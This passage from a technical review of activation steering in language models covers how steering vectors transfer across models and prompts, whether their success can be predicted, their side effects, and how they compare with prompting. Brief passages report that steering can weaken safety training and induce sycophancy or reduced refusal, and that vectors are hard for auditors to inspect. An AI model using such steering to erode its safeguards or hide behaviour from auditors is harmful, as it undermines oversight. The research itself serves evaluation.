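In Qwen3-1.7B itself, the direction cut tokens by 45.8% on GSM8K and lowered accuracy by 0.8 points. On MATH500, it cut tokens by 31.3% and lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Directions from other traces were nearly the same, with cosine similarities of at least 0.93, so the choice of problem mattered little.

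The direction also worked after conversion. On 400 maths questions, it cut token use by 30–35% at all four model sizes, the largest with 235 billion parameters. Vitenko had to choose the steering strength again for each model, using separate questions. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3–7 points at every size.

Those losses may come from removing useful checks along with useless ones. A probe predicted fairly well (AUROC 0.84) whether the next check would correct a wrong answer. But two attempts to make the steering more selective did not improve the balance between length and accuracy, so the converted direction still had the original's main weakness.

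All of these models belong to one family. RISER had almost no effect when transferred across model families, but that was a harder test because its router and vectors had to work together.

Another option is to build a new vector for each model, and the results for one model give some idea of what to expect in the next. When Tan and colleagues built separate vectors for Llama and Qwen, much the same behaviours were easy to steer in both, with a rank correlation of 0.769, or 0.586 with altered prompts. But a behaviour can be easy to steer in one model and hardly steerable in a smaller one from the same family, as happened with Gemma-3 12B and Gemma-3 4B in the hint experiment.

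### Predicting success beforehand

A good predictor of how well steering carries over would save people from testing every vector in every setting. Calculating the agreement between training pairs takes little compute, but the evidence for using it as a predictor comes from one model and from two-option questions about behaviour. Agreement also does not show whether the prompts or tasks will change later.

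For changes of prompt, Tan and colleagues compared a transferred vector with one built for the new prompt. If $s(v_A, B)$ is the steerability that a vector from prompt A produces with prompt B, then

$$\text{relative steerability} = \frac{s(v_A, B)}{s(v_B, B)}$$

A relative steerability of 1 means the transferred vector works as well as the new one. Vectors tended to transfer better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts, but the relationship was weak. The rank correlation between the difference in behaviour and relative steerability was −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. This relationship is inconvenient because people often want to steer a model where it behaves differently from how they would like.

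Across the four hints on GPQA, Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between how well a probe could detect that a model would mention the hint and how well steering worked, in any of their three models. With only four hints per model and probe AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.70, they could have missed a moderate relationship. When they compared the three datasets, steering worked better where the probe was more accurate in Gemma-3 12B, but not in the other two models.

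Pinto tested a different kind of readability, which Billa proposed in 2026 for predicting whether steering will work within one setting. It measures how accurately a concept can be decoded from a model's activations using the model's own output step. Pinto used it to predict how half-effect strength changes between chat and agents in four model families. The predictions were off by 68.8 units on average, compared with 9.4 for predicting the average change every time. A vector's readability in chat therefore seems to be a poor guide to the strength an agent needs, though this result doesn't count against using the measure within one setting, as Billa proposed.

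Pinto's own predictor looked much better at first, ranking the first four cases perfectly and then all five. Before testing Gemma-3-12B, Pinto recorded the predictor's forecast that the agent would need stronger steering than chat, with the largest relative increase of all the models. In the test, the agent needed 38% weaker steering than chat. A random ranking of four cases has a 1 in 24 chance of being perfect, so the early success was weak evidence, especially for a predictor chosen because it fitted those cases.

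## Side effects, and steering compared with prompting

A vector that makes a model check its answer to the river problem may also make it wordier or worse at arithmetic. Anyone using the vector has to decide how much of this to accept, and whether a written instruction would also get the model to check its answer, with fewer side effects.

### Why a stronger push costs more

A steering vector usually overlaps with the directions of other behaviours, so a stronger push increases the unwanted changes along with the wanted one. The wanted change eventually levels off, because a response that already shows a behaviour throughout can't show much more of it, but the unwanted changes keep growing. On AxBench, Wu and colleagues found that increasing the strength steadily lowered the score for answering the user's request, whichever steering method they used. At the earlier of the two layers they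 tested in each model, responses also showed less of the concept at high strengths. Very strong pushes probably take the activation so far from its usual range that the later layers can't turn it into fluent text.

### How much steering a model can take

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, looks for the strongest effect available within a fixed loss of ability. The study measures ability with three sets of multiple-choice questions: MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene continues. For each set k and strength α, let $L_k(\alpha)$ be the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy. With a budget of ε, a strength is acceptable if

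$$\min_k L_k(\alpha) \ge -\varepsilon$$

Raj then picks the acceptable strength that changes the behaviour most. Suppose a strength of 1 makes the target answer 8 points more likely and a strength of 2 makes it 15 points more likely, with worst lower bounds of −2 and −4 points respectively. Raj would pick 1 with a budget of 3 points and 2 with a budget of 5. Repeating this for different budgets traces a frontier of the largest change in behaviour available for each loss of ability.

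Raj applied contrastive activation addition to four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, steering them towards and away from seven behaviours, such as sycophancy and refusal. For each of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, Raj fixed the layer and strength before testing on new questions.

With a loss limit of 1 point, not steering was the best acceptable choice in 32 cases. Of the other 24 settings, 23 still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 stayed within the limit. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit, and with 5 points, 43 of 56 did. Most of the usable settings are therefore available at a limit of 3 points, and raising it further adds few. On average across all settings, steering shifted the probability of the target answer by about 12 points.

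The failures at 1 point are partly because the tests are small. If steering changed 8% of 1,500 answers, improving half and worsening half, there would be no net loss, but the lower bound would still be more than a point below zero.

The budget also protects only what the three tests measure. Raj tested the settings chosen for a 3-point budget on GSM8K, and accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points. With only 64 questions, the loss was clear in just 14 of the 56 individual cases. The models' perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly they predict it, rose by 6.6% on average, and by more at higher strengths. The damage may not have shown up on the three tests because they require a single choice, whereas an early mistake in a written solution can spoil everything after it. The same could happen when steering a long reasoning trace.

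Other problems appeared when models wrote freely. Steering towards sycophancy raised the sycophancy score and steering away from it lowered the score, but steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both slightly raised the hallucination score. When Raj steered Llama 3.1 away from refusal, the model failed to finish 7 of 24 responses within 4,096 tokens.

### What different methods damage

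*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on SteerScope, a wider set of tests. One of its 15 measures is how clearly a response expresses the intended concept. Eleven cover side effects: fluency, relevance to the request, obedience to exact instructions, language understanding, knowledge, maths, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and refusal of harmless ones. The other three measure how well a method works in other languages and how much it depends on the number and choice of training examples.

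To combine the 11 side effects, the researchers divide each loss by the range of its scale, $s_j$, and take the average:

$$D(\alpha) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11} \frac{x_j(0) - x_j(\alpha)}{s_j}$$

Here $x_j(\alpha)$ is the score on measure j at strength α, with the sign reversed where a lower score is better. A drop of 0.4 on the 0-to-2 fluency scale counts as 0.2, and a drop of 10 percentage points on MMLU counts as 0.1.

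In both sizes of Gemma-2 tested, no activation method expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt without causing more side effects overall. One of the best methods, A-PSR, learns to imitate the effect of a prompt and varies the strength of that effect from token to token. In the 9-billion-parameter model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 out of 2, with an average loss of 0.12 across the 11 side-effect measures. The result hardly depends on weighting these measures equally. In more than 99.8% of random weightings, no method beat the prompt on both counts, and this figure was still about 90% when a few measures had most of the weight.

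The next table shows part of the damage in the larger model, measured with English requests and 50 concepts. All three scales run from 0 to 2, and a negative loss is an improvement. A language model wrote the "tailored prompt" for each concept. The "blunt prompt" tells the model it must mention the concept even if this makes no sense.

| Method | Gain in concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
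|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Blunt prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| RePS (vector trained on preferred responses) | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| ReFT-r1 (vector trained to detect and steer) | 1.24 | 0.91 | 0.22 |
| Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The trained vectors mostly reduce relevance, so the text stays readable but drifts away from the request. The difference of means and the sparse autoencoder feature lose nearly as much in relevance as they gain in expressing the concept, or more.

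The damage was often greater when the requests were not in English. In the smaller model, steering with a difference of means reduced relevance by 0.27 in English and by an average of 0.61 in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, while the tailored prompt reduced it by 0.11 in English and by an average of 0.20 in those four languages. However, some vectors slightly improved MMLU scores at low strength, and reversing them removed the improvement or turned it into a loss.

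Some methods may work better than these numbers suggest, because Yang and colleagues applied all the single-layer methods at layer 20. That layer is 77% of the way through the smaller model and 48% of the way through the larger one. In Raj's four models, the best layers were between 35% and 70% of the way through.

### Forecasting side effects

Testing every vector for every possible side effect would take a lot of computation, so Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tried to predict the effects from unsteered text. To check their predictions, they steered three models with about 50 vectors each and had a language model score the responses for 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4.

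Each vector changed an average of 22 to 33 other behaviours, depending on the model. A typical effect was 0.20–0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. Nearly two thirds of the variation followed one pattern, in which responses became either longer and more explanatory or shorter and plainer.

The cosine similarity between two vectors is a weak guide to side effects, though people often use it to estimate them. It gives a single value for each pair, while the side effect can depend on which of the two vectors is used to steer. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit uncertainty more often, while steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with reliable effects both ways, 18–26% had opposite signs like this. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Raj found much the same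 with seven vectors, where similarity was weakly related to the direction of a side effect (a rank correlation of 0.29) and almost unrelated to its size (0.04).

Ong and colleagues instead treat the steered behaviour i and the affected behaviour j differently:

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = (W v_i)\cdot r_j$$

The steering vector for behaviour i is $v_i$, and W estimates its effect a few layers later. The probe $r_j$ detects behaviour j at that later layer. Suppose W is the identity, the vectors are $v_1 = (1, 0)$ and $v_2 = (1, 2)$, and the probes are $r_1 = (1, -1)$ and $r_2 = (1, 0)$. Steering behaviour 1 changes behaviour 2 by +1, but steering behaviour 2 changes behaviour 1 by −1. The cosine similarity of the two vectors is 0.45 in both cases.

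Fitting W and the probes took at most about 2,000 unsteered responses per model, whereas measuring the side effects directly took about 128,000 steered ones. Among the strongest tenth of its predictions, the method got the direction of the effect right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common direction. It was less good at finding the largest effects. Knowing which behaviours other vectors tend to change worked better for that, but requires steering the model first.

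The forecasts can help someone decide which behaviours to test, but they are too unreliable to replace the tests. They are also affected by errors in the scores that a language model gave the responses, and human ratings reproduced that model's ordering on only four of 15 main behaviours.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) found that steering can also weaken a model's safety training, even when the intended behaviour has no obvious connection with safety. The steering vector's similarity to the refusal direction predicted this effect well in five of their six models, but Ong and colleagues found no such relationship for refusal in theirs. Similarity may therefore help predict some effects in some models, but low similarity doesn't show that a vector is safe.

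### Steering against a written prompt

AxBench is a good starting point for comparing steering with prompting because it scores both in the same way. Its harmonic mean of the scores for concept (C), request (I) and fluency (F) is

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}$$

A response with scores of 2, 1 and 2 gets 1.5, while one with 2, 0 and 2 gets 0.

Averaged over two models and two layers in each, prompting scored 0.894. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, scored 0.543, and a difference of means scored 0.239. Prompting's score rose from about 0.7 in the model with 2 billion parameters to 1.07 in the one with 9 billion, while ReFT-r1 did no better in the larger model.

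Steering has since outscored prompting on this kind of measure, but not in every test. In Yang and colleagues' tests of the larger model in English, A-PSR with 144 training examples per concept improved the combined score by 1.18, compared with 1.03 for the tailored prompt. In a separate test with 24 examples per concept, A-PSR improved the score by 0.91 and the prompt improved it by 1.06. A-PSR also has side effects that AxBench doesn't measure.

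The precision of the target matters too. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested targets at three levels of detail. A coarse target might be to make the text more redundant, a medium one to restate each point immediately, and a fine one to include the characters "(i.e.,". The table shows their results averaged over three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three kinds of target: personality, sentiment and language. The score is again a harmonic mean, but on a scale from 0 to 4.

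| Method | Coarse | Medium | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three pairs of examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Difference of means | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

For coarse targets, both vectors roughly matched the plain prompt. For fine ones, the difference of means hardly worked, and increasing the strength often damaged the text without producing the required words. One would expect this from a constant push, which can make the whole response more repetitive but cannot specify that one exact phrase should appear at one suitable point.

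Xu and colleagues suggest that this helps explain AxBench's results, because many of its targets come from automatic labels for sparse autoencoder features and are often narrow.

### Why the comparisons disagree

In *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) survey more than 130 papers and conclude that methods acting on a model's internal representations tend to control behaviour better than prompting, which is the opposite of AxBench's conclusion.

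Part of the disagreement comes from the prompts. In SteerScope, the blunt prompt lost more than ten times as much relevance as the tailored one, and in Xu and colleagues' tests, prompting with three pairs of examples beat steering even on coarse targets. The same vector can therefore do better or worse than prompting depending on how much work went into the prompt. Researchers who introduce a steering method may also tune it more carefully than the prompt they compare it with.

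The targets and methods also differ. Steering is more likely to do well when the target is a broad trait such as honesty than when it is an exact phrase. The survey also includes methods that change the model's weights, while the benchmarks count these as fine-tuning or leave them out. The survey's conclusion and AxBench's can both be right about the comparisons they cover.

Neither AxBench nor SteerScope shows whether steering or prompting is better for selecting a reasoning pattern. Both score how well a concept is expressed in responses of at most 128 tokens, far shorter than most reasoning traces. Xu and colleagues built a separate set of reasoning targets, but their sample question asks how the model would decide whether a move in a board game is allowed. The preferred answer describes deducing this from the rules, so a model could score well by describing deduction without using it.

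Prompting may compete less well with steering for controlling reasoning traces, because reasoning models often ignore instructions about them. The few direct comparisons are mixed. Telling a small distilled model to reflect less worked, while a steering vector built from that instruction did not. But suppressing planning experts shortened traces more than a fixed request for brevity did.

### Access, cost and inspection

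Steering requires access to a model's activations, which usually means having its weights. Users of a closed model can write prompts but can't add a steering vector unless the provider offers that option. Prompting and steering can both be used on an open model, and Wehner and colleagues note that combining them can give stronger control.

Adding a vector takes very little computation while the model is running, and the operator can change its strength for each request. Finding a safe strength takes much more computation. For every behaviour in every model, Raj tried eight strengths on 4,418 multiple-choice questions, or about 35,000 answers, before testing the chosen settings on new data. A new model would need the same search and testing. A prompt needs testing too, but people can usually write a reasonable first version from a description of what they want.

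A prompt also takes up space in the model's context window. This hardly matters for a short instruction like "check your answer", but it does for a set of long worked examples or a list of thousands of skills. A steering vector uses no context space, although a controller that chooses vectors may need a second model running alongside the first.

Prompts are also easier for other people to inspect than steering vectors. A company can hide either from its users, but an auditor who obtains a prompt can read its instructions. A vector is a list of thousands of numbers, and its label describes only what its maker intended. A vector labelled "thoroughness" might change two dozen other behaviours, and an auditor would need the model as well as the vector to find out.
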